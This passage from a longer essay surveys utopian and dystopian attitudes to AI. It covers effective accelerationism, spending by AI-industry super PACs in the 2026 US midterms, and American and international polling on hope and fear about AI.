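In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci instead compared the popular books of futurists and roboticists, including Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, to ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He argued that writers in both traditions feel alienated from the present world and expect a transformed one to replace it, where people will have new, perfected bodies. In the modern version, uploading a mind to a computer takes the place of resurrection.

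Some effective accelerationists use religious language themselves. Verdon calls the movement a "meta-religion", and others in it speak of a "thermodynamic god". In *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, a young machine-learning scientist tells Dodds that both camps of AI designers believe humans will create God within twenty years.

The parallel with apocalyptic writing fits Kurzweil better than it fits people who warn about AI. Apocalyptic writers promised the faithful that history would end well, and Kurzweil is similarly confident. Yudkowsky once shared this confidence but lost it when he concluded that nature was "allowed to kill me" however good his intentions were.

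Extropians rejected the comparison to religion. More told The Observer that everything he published had to seem scientifically possible, and that his ideas needed no new physics. He had only followed a chain of reasoning further than most people would. This doesn't prove him right, but he had a point, because a resemblance to religion can't settle whether a forecast is true. A warning about an approaching asteroid would also describe the end of the world, and astronomers would still check it with a telescope. Geraci's comparison is more useful for explaining why visions of AI move people so strongly, and why the hopeful ones can attract devoted believers without much evidence.

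### Effective accelerationism

The most visible organised utopians of recent years are the supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose name is a play on effective altruism. An anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos, after Jeff Bezos of Amazon, announced it in May 2022 in what he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost". In December 2023 Forbes identified him as Verdon, a French-Canadian physicist who had worked in an experimental lab at Google and then started an AI hardware company called Extropic.

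Verdon said in an online discussion that friends who worked on powerful technologies were depressed because everyone told them they were bad people. According to Roose in *The Automation Race*, he wanted an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes". The New Atlantis, which is sympathetic, links this to a wider mood, in which many engineers felt discouraged. The technology industry had lost much of its public admiration after 2016, and by 2023 leading AI researchers were asking for limits on their own work.

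The doctrine starts from the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that energy in a closed system eventually spreads out until nothing can use it. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter tends to arrange itself into forms that speed this up, including living things. Verdon extends the theory from life to intelligence, companies and capitalism. He thinks each uses up energy more effectively than the one before. He concludes that humanity should build AGI, spread through the galaxy and use as much energy as possible, because the universe favours this.

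Both steps are weak. England's theory is contested, and he did not apply it to economics. Even if the universe tended towards greater energy use, that wouldn't make greater energy use good. People often prefer to slow down natural processes, as they do with dams and refrigerators.

It is also unclear whether the strict version of e/acc is a utopian vision for humans. Its founders say they have no special loyalty to biological life, and in their early manifesto they looked forward to creating "unthinkable next-generation lifeforms". Peter Park, an AI researcher at MIT who runs a safety group, calls e/acc an ideology "inspired by replacing humanity with AI". Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer who supports the movement, argues that this would be evolution, not extinction.

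Most of its supporters seem to want something more ordinary. Nick Davidov, an investor, told Dodds that faster growth would produce the resources to repair whatever harm progress does. Supporters want companies to publish their AI systems openly because they think many competing systems would keep a dangerous one in check. They don't necessarily oppose safety research. Bayeslord, another anonymous founder, welcomed work on making AI reliable but wanted the "apocalyptoids" to lose.

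By late 2023 e/acc had powerful admirers. Marc Andreessen added the label to his online profile and named Beff Jezos and Bayeslord among the "patron saints" of his manifesto. Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, signalled support, and Altman joked to Beff Jezos that "you cannot out-accelerate me". In November hundreds of people, mostly young men, went to an e/acc party in a San Francisco nightclub, where a banner read "Accelerate or Die". The musician Grimes, who played there, said she deeply disagreed with the movement and wanted to encourage discussion in "enemy territory".

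Later that month OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and many e/acc supporters called it an attack by doomers. Dodds's source, who knew the board's thinking, said that existential risk had played little part and that the directors were mainly worried about Altman escaping their supervision. When Altman returned within a week, e/acc gained momentum.

E/acc had hardly any organisation behind its publicity. Malcolm Collins, who leads a movement for higher birth rates and had hoped to find allies, told Dodds that e/acc had no conferences, meetings or foundations that he could see. He exaggerated slightly, since there were parties and hackathons, but nobody was building an institute. A website run by supporters called Verdon "the primary leader of the leaderless movement". The New Atlantis concedes that e/acc is clearer about what it opposes than about what it wants. This resembles what the investor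 Peter Thiel called "indefinite optimism", the belief that the future will be better without any particular plan for it. Some other technological optimists have been more specific. Supporters of "progress studies", for example, campaign for more housing, clean energy and scientific research, but AI isn't their main subject.

### Its influence on government

Roose reported in December 2023 that officials in Washington were warning about e/acc's growing influence. American policy later moved in the direction e/acc supporters wanted. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on safe AI, and David Sacks became Trump's AI adviser. Jim O'Neill, one of the technology figures The New Atlantis had named as interested in e/acc, became deputy health secretary that year.

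It would be hard to show that e/acc caused any of this. Technology investors and AI companies also opposed strict regulation, and they had lobbyists and money that e/acc lacked. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds that competitive pressure decides how companies develop AI and that ideologies "don't really matter that much". As an opponent of e/acc, he had a reason to play down its importance. But his explanation accounts for much of what happened, because a movement that asks for what the industry already wants will appear to succeed even if it has no influence on officials.

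E/acc's main contribution may have been to give investors and engineers a moral vocabulary for opposing limits on AI. It let them call regulation wrong, where before 2022 opponents could call it expensive or premature. Nobody has measured how many people this persuaded, and the OpenAI episode shows how readily supporters credited the movement with events that had other causes.

### Counting followers

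Counts of people on either side come from different years and measure different kinds of commitment. The table lists the dated figures, and the discussion below covers which can be compared.

| Group or statement | What the figure counts | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extropy Institute | Paid-up members | about 360 | 1995 |
| Extropians mailing list | Further people on the list | about 500 | 1995 |
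| e/acc | Guests at one gathering | about 65 | around the end of 2023 |
| e/acc | Guests at the nightclub party | hundreds | November 2023 |
| AI safety field | Full-time staff or equivalent | about 400 | 2022 |
| AI safety field | Full-time staff or equivalent | about 1,100 | 2025 |
| Open letter asking for a six-month pause | Initial signatories | over 1,000 | March 2023 |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Signatories at leading AI companies | 1,171 | July 2026 |

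A direct comparison between the Extropians and the safety field would be unfair to both. An Extropian paid $30 a year and could easily drop out, while a safety institute's employee has made the work a career but is also paid for it. The figures are also thirty years apart. In 1995 the Extropians had a magazine, members and conferences, and Yudkowsky's institute did not yet exist. Organised futurists were then overwhelmingly utopian, and the present imbalance developed later.

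A fairer comparison is around 2022, when the safety field already had hundreds of full-time staff, most at institutes that would survive a loss of public interest, and e/acc was a new label on Twitter. By this measure, the people who warn about AI were much better organised, and the gap has grown since. The staff count includes researchers who never speak in public, but e/acc would still be far behind if they were left out.

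AI companies depend on people who want to build advanced AI, but comparing their whole workforce with the safety field's staff would be misleading. Many engineers work there for the salary or the technical problems, and others joined because they were worried about AI. *Pacing the Frontier* is evidence that they are not all utopians, since its signatories work for the companies that a slowdown would restrain.

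E/acc never produced a letter equivalent to *Pacing the Frontier*, so the two cannot be compared by signatures. Adding "e/acc" to an online profile is also a public declaration, but it carries less risk and commits nobody to a specific demand. An employee who signs *Pacing the Frontier* may have to defend it to a manager. Its 1,171 signatures are therefore stronger evidence of commitment than the same number of profiles would be. They are weak evidence of dystopian belief, however, because the statement also describes a much better future that AI could bring. A worried utopian, as Yudkowsky was in 2002, could sign it.

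The e/acc movement's best numbers come from events. A few hundred people at a party is a respectable turnout for an ideology about 18 months old, but some of them probably came to see Grimes. Pause AI, a protest group that wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful systems, asks people to stand outside offices holding signs. By early 2024, Dodds wrote, protesters demanding a pause had become a regular sight in San Francisco. Protesters give up an afternoon and get no free entertainment, so a small protest can show more commitment than a large party, though it may still represent fewer sympathisers.

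Audience figures include people who are not supporters, such as some viewers of ControlAI's sponsored videos and some of Kurzweil's readers. Both sides have had bestsellers, including *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, but sceptics may buy a book from either side to argue with it.

Utopians have also tried politics and religion, with little success. In 1992 Natasha Vita-More, a leading transhumanist, was elected councilperson for a Los Angeles district, but she ran with the Green Party, so not all her votes can be counted as support for transhumanism. The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church called Way of the Future to prepare for a godlike AI. He closed it a few years later, gave its remaining $175,000 or so to a civil rights fund, and announced in 2023 that he was reviving it. The church had no regular congregation, so it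 is hard to count as a following. Levandowski and most of the people who shared his hopes could do most of what they wanted for AI through their engineering work.

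## Money spent on elections and advertising

Effective accelerationism never built an institute, but Marc Andreessen, one of its best-known admirers, has since helped fund a large political operation. In the 2026 US midterm elections, that operation competed with groups that want stricter rules for AI. Both sides had to report much of their spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so their budgets are easier to compare in elections than in philanthropy.

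### Two networks and their donors

Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 on the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had rewarded friendly candidates in both parties and punished hostile ones. It supports Democrats through its affiliate Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. Leading the Future wants a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. According to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), its stated mission is to oppose policies that stifle innovation, help China overtake the United States in AI, or make AI's benefits harder to spread.

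Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Gage lists another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. These gifts total $75 million. Leading the Future's main committee had received just under $76 million by 14 October 2026, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026), so three households appear to have supplied nearly all of it.

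Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. It includes a nonprofit, Public First Action, and two super PACs, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. It wants states to keep their power over AI and wants legal protection for employees who expose dangerous work at AI companies. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, half of the $80 million that Scripps News reports it had raised. Anthropic ruled out using its money on elections, but a gift that covers a group's educational work can free other donations for campaigning. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own.

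Other groups were more hostile to the industry. Teachers' unions and AI company employees support Guardrails Alliance, which launched in June 2026 and wants to make industry money a liability for any candidate who benefits from it. Tomorrow Together, led by veterans of Democratic politics, also campaigned against candidates it considered too close to the industry.

Neither of the two large networks is simply utopian or dystopian. A post-election report carried by NDTV Profit calls both "unabashed promoters of AI", largely financed by the technology industry. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that their policies overlap. Both accept some safeguards, such as protections for children online, and they differ mainly over whether federal law should override state laws, though Carson said he could accept an override as part of a comprehensive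 federal law. The researcher Molly White told WYSU that the fight mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What each side spent

Published totals for the two sides differ by tens of millions of dollars.

| Source | For lighter rules | For stricter rules | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC | over $24m | $20m | The two networks' election spending to the end of June |
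| Gage | $27.9m | $44.4m | Independent expenditures to 6 November; the larger figure includes the groups hostile to the industry |
| NDTV Profit | at least $54m | over $63m | The two networks' spending on the midterms; the larger figure is Public First's own |

An independent expenditure is money a group spends urging people to vote for or against a candidate, without coordinating with any campaign. Gage took her figures from the publication Transformer's tracker. Transformer's *About This Tracker* says it covers selected committees with known ties to the AI industry. Stan cites a different tracker, Molly White's Tech Influence Watch, which put the total for AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The equivalent total in Gage's guide is $72.3 million.

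The figures in NDTV Profit probably include more than advertisements about federal candidates. Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.2 million by mid-October, close to the $54 million in that report, but $47 million of it went to other committees. If one committee gives $10 million to an affiliate that spends it on television, adding the two amounts counts the same money twice. Public First's own total may include its nonprofit's educational work, which does not count as an independent expenditure.

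The tracker, however, seems to miss some of the industry's spending. Leading the Future had spent $24 million by the end of June, and Stan reports about $10 million more for the general election. The total is about $34 million, compared with the tracker's $27.9 million. In one South Carolina race, the tracker recorded $3.2 million, while the press reported $4.8 million.

Sledge calculates from FEC records that the two networks together spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Leading the Future spent $24 million of that, which leaves at most about $27 million for Public First. Public First had spent only $1.1 million on the general election by 26 October, according to HR NEWS (2026). By this rough arithmetic, Leading the Future spent somewhat more on candidates overall than Public First did, and the side that wanted stricter rules outspent its opponents only with the help of allied groups. One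 ally, the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, paid for a super PAC that spent $3.3 million on a single race.

Leading the Future's lead is much bigger in fundraising announcements. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million, nearly twice what its main committee had received by October. Some of the difference may have gone to affiliates, but NDTV Profit describes the $140 million as committed, and donors can change their minds, as Brockman did in September when he withdrew from a planned second gift of $25 million. The network also routed over $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

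These totals predate the post-election reports that committees had to file by 3 December, so the final figures may be higher. Coverage of those filings in the Hindustan Times (2026) focused on Elon Musk, who gave $486 million to Republican causes, several times what all the AI super PACs spent. His money is hard to assign to either side, since he opposed most Democrats for reasons that had little to do with AI and had endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans. Less than half of that went to Leading the Future. Counting all of it as support for faster AI would make the industry's side look far richer than its opponents.

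### The defeat of Alex Bores

Both networks spent more on one Democratic primary in Manhattan than on any other race. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to oppose him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June. With 85% of the votes counted, Lasher had 39.1% and Bores had 35%.

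Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but Bores's supporters had outspent it by almost two to one, so his defeat is weak evidence of the power of money on either side. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. New York's governor and the city's former mayor, Michael Bloomberg, backed him, and a super PAC that Bloomberg supported spent $10 million on him. Leading the Future accepted the final version of the Act, which the governor had weakened, and objected to Bores largely because he had wanted it to go further. Voters were therefore choosing between two supporters of AI regulation, and the industry's spending against Bores did not elect an opponent of it.

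The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety rules, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened. But Calvin is an ally of Bores, and $15 million of friendly advertising would also have made Bores better known.

Leading the Future lost support within the industry because of the race. OpenAI's employees objected strongly to Brockman's role, and he then withdrew from the second donation. Ron Conway, the only named Democrat among its funders, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. That month Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Both networks also became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

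### The November results

Most of the candidates the industry backed won in November. Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 had won and two were in undecided races when NDTV Profit reported the figures. Public First backed 17, and ten won. A high win rate is weak evidence that the spending changed results, because a network can back candidates who would have won anyway. Most of Leading the Future's general-election money went to safe seats, and it lost all three of the competitive general-election races that Gage lists, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina.

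Its largest loss was in South Carolina. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Miller and colleagues report that the super PACs spent the money in the final weeks, as the seat began to look vulnerable. Heavy spending in such a race is partly a response to the candidate's weakness, so a loss is unsurprising.

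Democrats gained at least 45 House seats and nine Senate seats, so it is hard to tell what effect any group's money had. The effect of party is clearest in Public First's results. It supported candidates from both parties who fitted its aims. The Democrats it supported won, but most of the Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, its Republican, Scott Singer, lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in the primaries. Only two of the 40 candidates to whom Musk gave at least $100,000 won.

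All the candidates opposed by groups hostile to the industry lost, including six targeted by Tomorrow Together and five that Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election. Most were Republicans, and the Democratic wave may have defeated them anyway. The clearest exception is Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against him, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. A swing against Republicans can't explain his defeat, but many other factors could.

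Local votes on data centres are better evidence, because voters decide on the project itself and the measure carries no party label. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 such measures across ten states, with the one exception in Harwood, North Dakota. Democrats running for governor in Texas and for the Senate in Ohio also campaigned on unease about data centres and beat Republicans. But these results reflect views of the buildings, and a voter who expects AI to cure cancer can still oppose having a huge user of electricity and water next door.

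### What the advertisements said

Many of the AI super PACs' advertisements did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that this was true of most of the advertisements in the Texas congressional primaries, where polls had found most voters sceptical of AI. American Mission spent about $372,000 on one that praised Chris Gober, a Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". Its closest reference to AI was to investment in technology to "defeat China". Another advertisement, for Jessica Steinmann, promised to advance American innovation, support the police and make life more affordable.

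Public First's affiliates were just as discreet about their purpose, including in their names. The candidates they supported did not sound as if they expected AI to bring disaster. Colin Allred, a Texas Democrat, used Anthropic's Claude to put a chatbot on his website in the form of his six-month-old puppy. He said that Congress needed people who "aren't afraid of" the technology but would set rules for it. Alex Mealer, a Republican with $234,000 of support from Defending Our Values, wanted American dominance over China and uniform national rules, which sounds closer to Leading the Future's programme than to Public First's.

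The Bores race was openly about AI, but the argument was still about regulation. An early advertisement against Bores warned that laws like his would create a patchwork of state rules and "crush innovation". The dispute was about who should write the rules and what they would cost businesses, not about human extinction or a world without disease.

The extreme futures came up more often in politicians' own statements. Georgia's senator Jon Ossoff, after winning re-election, accused technology tycoons of building bunkers while warning that their own AI could wipe out humanity. He used the fear of extinction to attack the rich, much as other Democrats used data centres. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates Leading the Future spent the most to support, mentioned both visions in one sentence: "AI could potentially cure cancer, but it could also destroy our kids." He also asked for federal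 safeguards, so the network's support had not made him an opponent of regulation. Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida, endorsed state AI rules after the network had spent over $2 million on advertisements for him.

Campaign professionals had good reason to avoid grand visions, because an advertisement has to win votes in one district within a few weeks and a promise about the 2040s does little to help. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes told Miller and colleagues that even the message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where it was most needed. This spending is therefore good evidence of how much donors cared about the rules for AI, but it bought very little publicity for either a utopian or a dystopian future.

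### Image advertising and lobbying

Visions of the future fit more naturally in issue advertisements, which promote a cause without asking anyone to vote for a candidate. Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, for this purpose, and it can run these advertisements without disclosing its donors. Leading the Future describes its agenda as "positive" and "forward-looking". But the election totals exclude issue advertising, the part of the industry's spending most likely to promote a hopeful picture of AI, because it doesn't count as an independent expenditure.

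The side that wants stricter rules has a larger sum on public record. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action can pay for public education on AI policy. The sum is more than five times what the Future of Life Institute gave in grants in 2025, so an AI company is now one of the biggest funders of public communication about AI's risks.

Lobbying is a third channel, and established companies dominate it. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, according to WYSU, although the larger companies also lobby on subjects such as privacy and trade. Anthropic spent $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's $1.02 million.

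Equal spending wouldn't give the two sides equal influence, because a federal law is easier to stop than to pass. Most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes, so a group that is content with no new federal rules can succeed with 41 senators. This helps Leading the Future block regulation it dislikes, but its main aim, a national law that overrides state laws, also needs 60 votes. By July 2026, Republicans in Congress had tried several times to pass such a law and failed each time.

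## How many people hope and how many fear

Campaign advertisements in 2026 seldom described a future with AI, so election results are weak evidence of which future voters expect. Pollsters have asked people directly, but mostly about their attitudes to AI, and only a few questions come close to asking about utopia or dystopia. The answers still put rough limits on how many people could hold either vision.

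### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Pew Research Center, a Washington polling organisation, has asked American adults since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the latest results. In a survey of 3,488 adults conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026, 52% said they were more concerned, 9% said they were more excited, and 37% said they felt both equally.

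In 2021, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 18% were more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). Most of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when it jumped from 38% to 52%. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, while excitement has hovered around 10%. Among adults under 30, however, concern kept rising after 2023 and reached 55% in 2026, the first time it was the majority view in that age group.

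Other pollsters also find more fear than hope. *Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits* (Smith, 2026) reports a March NBC News poll of registered voters in which 57% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits and 34% thought the opposite. In the same poll, 26% had positive feelings about AI and 46% had negative ones. Of the topics NBC tested, only the Democratic Party and Iran were less popular.

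In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 8,559 people through online panels how optimistic or pessimistic they were about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole. Of these, 18% were optimistic, 39% were pessimistic and 29% were not sure. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

### How the choice of answers changes the result

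The share of Americans who are hopeful about AI depends heavily on whether a poll lets people answer that it will do as much good as harm. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, did not offer that answer. In it, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in day-to-day life, and 34% expected more good than harm. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from a survey with Bentley University, did offer a middle answer, and just over half of respondents chose it. Only 9% said that AI did more good than harm.

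Two more surveys asked about the future and offered a middle answer. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked 5,119 adults in February about the next 20 years. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,320 adults in June and July about the next ten years.

| Poll | What people judged | Hopeful | Fearful | Equal or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
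| NBC, reported by Smith | Benefits against risks | 34% | 57% | not offered |
| Quinnipiac University | Good or harm in day-to-day life | 34% | 55% | not offered |
| Gallup | Good or harm in general | 9% | 39% | 52% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Impact on society over 20 years | 16% | 40% | 31% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Impact on the country over 10 years | 18% | 39% | 35% |
| Pew Research Center | Feelings about AI in daily life | 9% | 52% | 37% |

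Fear leads in every row, by 21 to 43 percentage points. But in the three polls that asked for a judgement and allowed a mixed answer, about 40% of Americans thought AI was doing or would do more harm than good. The rest expected benefits, thought good and harm would balance, or did not know. The common claim that most Americans expect AI to turn out badly is therefore true only in polls that make them choose a side.

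The share of hopeful answers falls more than the share of fearful ones when a middle answer is available. About a third of Americans lean towards hope when they have to choose, but half or more of them seem to prefer a mixed answer when one is offered. Part of the difference may come from who was interviewed, since NBC questioned registered voters and the other polls questioned adults in general. The questions also range from present feelings to the state of society in 2046.

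Quinnipiac University also asked about excitement and concern separately, and found that 35% of adults were at least somewhat excited and 80% at least somewhat concerned. These shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% were both. Only 6% were very excited, compared with 38% who were very concerned. Strong feelings of both kinds were more common among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. In that group, 12% were very excited and half were very concerned, compared with 3% and 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

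### What people are worried about

Most of the fears about AI that have been measured concern everyday life rather than a machine uprising. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's likely effect on 13 parts of life over the next ten years, seven in a survey in February and March and six in the summer. People were most negative about privacy and data security, where 69% expected harm and 6% expected improvement. For children's safety online the figures were 61% and 11%, and for jobs 58% and 12%. About half expected AI to make news and online information less accurate.

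Medical research was the only one of the 13 areas where more people expected a positive effect from AI than a negative one, by 57% to 16%. This matters for the count of utopians because curing disease is the benefit that company leaders promise most often. Many Americans accept a modest version of that promise while remaining doubtful about AI as a whole. They are less sure about AI in patient care. When Quinnipiac University asked about health care, 45% expected AI to do more harm than good and 43% expected more good than harm. In addition, 81% would want a human as well as an AI to read their medical scans, even if the AI had proved more accurate.

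Most polls find that people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pew Research Center found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expected more. Gallup found that 79% expected fewer jobs within ten years. Those expecting fewer jobs would be right even if employment fell by only 2%, a loss comparable to a bad recession but not a dystopia. These questions did not cover how many jobs would be lost or whether new income would replace lost wages, so the results don't show how many people expect mass unemployment and how many expect smaller losses, such as fewer call centres.

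People also worry much less about themselves than about the country. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70% expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. The Annenberg survey in the spring asked more broadly whether people worried about losing their job or having their hours cut, and about four in ten of those who work did. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll with a similar pattern. Voters who thought AI hurt outnumbered those who thought it helped by 50 points on privacy and 35 points on job creation, but by only five points on people's daily lives.

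These views are consistent, since a worker can believe that AI will eliminate one job in ten and reasonably expect to keep their own. But gloomy answers about society often come from people who expect to be all right themselves.

Polls differ on whether young adults are the most worried about work. In the Quinnipiac poll, the youngest generation of adults was the most pessimistic, with 81% expecting fewer job opportunities. A YouGov survey of 2,064 adults in May, reported by CBS News (2026), found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. In the Gallup survey, 75% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, compared with 84% of people aged 45 to 59. The evidence is stronger that young people are especially negative about AI in general, since Pew, Gallup and Annenberg all support this.

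Some fears concern national security. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) describes a Gallup survey in which nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, including 43% who thought it very likely. An attack could be anything from a hacked power station to a war, so the poll doesn't measure what kind of world people expect to follow.

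### Electricity bills and the exit polls

Data centres became the most visible AI issue of the 2026 elections, but opposition to them is not necessarily fear of AI. In the NBC News exit poll from November, reported by Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23% of voters called data centres a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Gage's guide to AI politics gives the combined 56% as a figure for AI and data centres together, but Nazzaro and Frazin describe the question as one about data centres. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy mattered more to voters. In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a company building a data centre in their community.

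Quinnipiac University asked opponents of a local data centre for their reasons, and 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The pollsters offered only those three reasons, so the results show that practical complaints are widespread but not how many opponents also fear AI.

The Annenberg surveys offer a better test because 1,241 people took part in both the spring and the summer. Over those four months, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. Opposition to data centres therefore grew without a measurable rise in pessimism about AI.

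The two attitudes tend to go together. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from the network's exit poll that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that those voters opposed a data centre in their community. Voters who thought AI would help society were more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which warns about AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent rising energy prices to voters and also their fear of "being replaced by AI". He has an interest in that interpretation, and the Annenberg figures suggest that local costs can change opinion on their own.

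### How many people hold a utopian or dystopian vision?

None of the American polls described so far offered utopia as an answer. The closest substitutes are the most extreme answers to the Annenberg question about AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years. In the summer of 2026, 8% of adults expected that effect to be very positive and 21% expected it to be very negative. Dystopians could therefore outnumber utopians by more than two to one. But both figures probably overstate how many people hold a utopian or dystopian vision, because someone can expect a very negative effect from scams and cheating at school without picturing tyranny or extinction.

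These figures also miss some people. Someone who expects a catastrophe in 2050 might reasonably call the next ten years good, and someone who expects abundance after a difficult decade might call them bad. Even with these faults, 8% suggests some following. It amounts to about 20 million American adults, far more than have ever joined an organisation for either side.

Support for the accelerationist position is much smaller. Gottfried and colleagues asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Only 2% said too slowly, while 63% said too quickly and 19% said the pace was about right. Careless answers could account for much of the 2%. Most people who expect great benefits from AI do not want it to advance faster. Wanting a slower pace does not imply wanting to ban automation, either. The Argument reports that voters oppose a ban in most industries, with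 software engineering and manufacturing as exceptions.

Questions about extinction produce larger numbers than the Annenberg survey might suggest. In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Larger shares were concerned about nuclear weapons and a world war ending the human race. Someone who puts the chance at 1% might sensibly be concerned, just as people insure houses that they don't expect to burn down. So 46% of Americans took the idea seriously, but far fewer held a dystopian forecast.

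### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) notes that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed in 2025. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34% across all 25 countries and 16% in South Korea.

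Even countries with low concern were not very excited. Most South Koreans said they felt both equally, and in none of the 25 countries were more than three in ten people mainly excited. The median was 16%. By this measure, the typical country is ambivalent, and the United States differs mainly in that many more people are worried and fewer are ambivalent.

The polling company Ipsos gets more hopeful answers, partly because it asks whether people agree that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of respondents in China agreed in 2024, as did 80% in Indonesia, 77% in Thailand, 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. The American figure is close to the third or so who take the hopeful side in American polls that offer no middle answer.

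Some of the gap comes from who answers the surveys. Ipsos interviews people online, and it warns that in countries such as China, India and Indonesia its respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. These are the people most likely to gain from new technology. Pew used interviewers in India, and concern was still low, at 19%. But only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the low concern.

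Trust in regulation is another likely reason. Poushter and colleagues found that 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, while Americans were split, with 44% trusting theirs. People who expect the state to prevent the worst abuses of AI have less reason to fear it. Rapid economic growth may matter too, since people whose families became much richer within a generation, as new technology arrived every few years, have a personal reason to connect the two. The newspapers these people read also present AI more hopefully, as the comparison of British, American, Chinese and Indian papers showed. Nobody has separated these influences from one another, and a confident government could produce both the trust and the hopeful coverage.

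Explanations that treat Asia as a whole don't work well for Japan. In the Ipsos surveys, Japanese respondents have been among the least nervous about AI and also among the least excited. Japan has some of the world's best-loved fictional robots, but friendly robots in popular culture may reduce fear without creating much hope.

The survey questions used abroad are about products and daily life, so the answers are not evidence that Chinese or Indonesian respondents believe in a world without disease or compulsory work. But the answers show that hope about AI is normal in several of the most populous countries, so reports that "people" fear AI are often about people in rich English-speaking countries.

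### Experts

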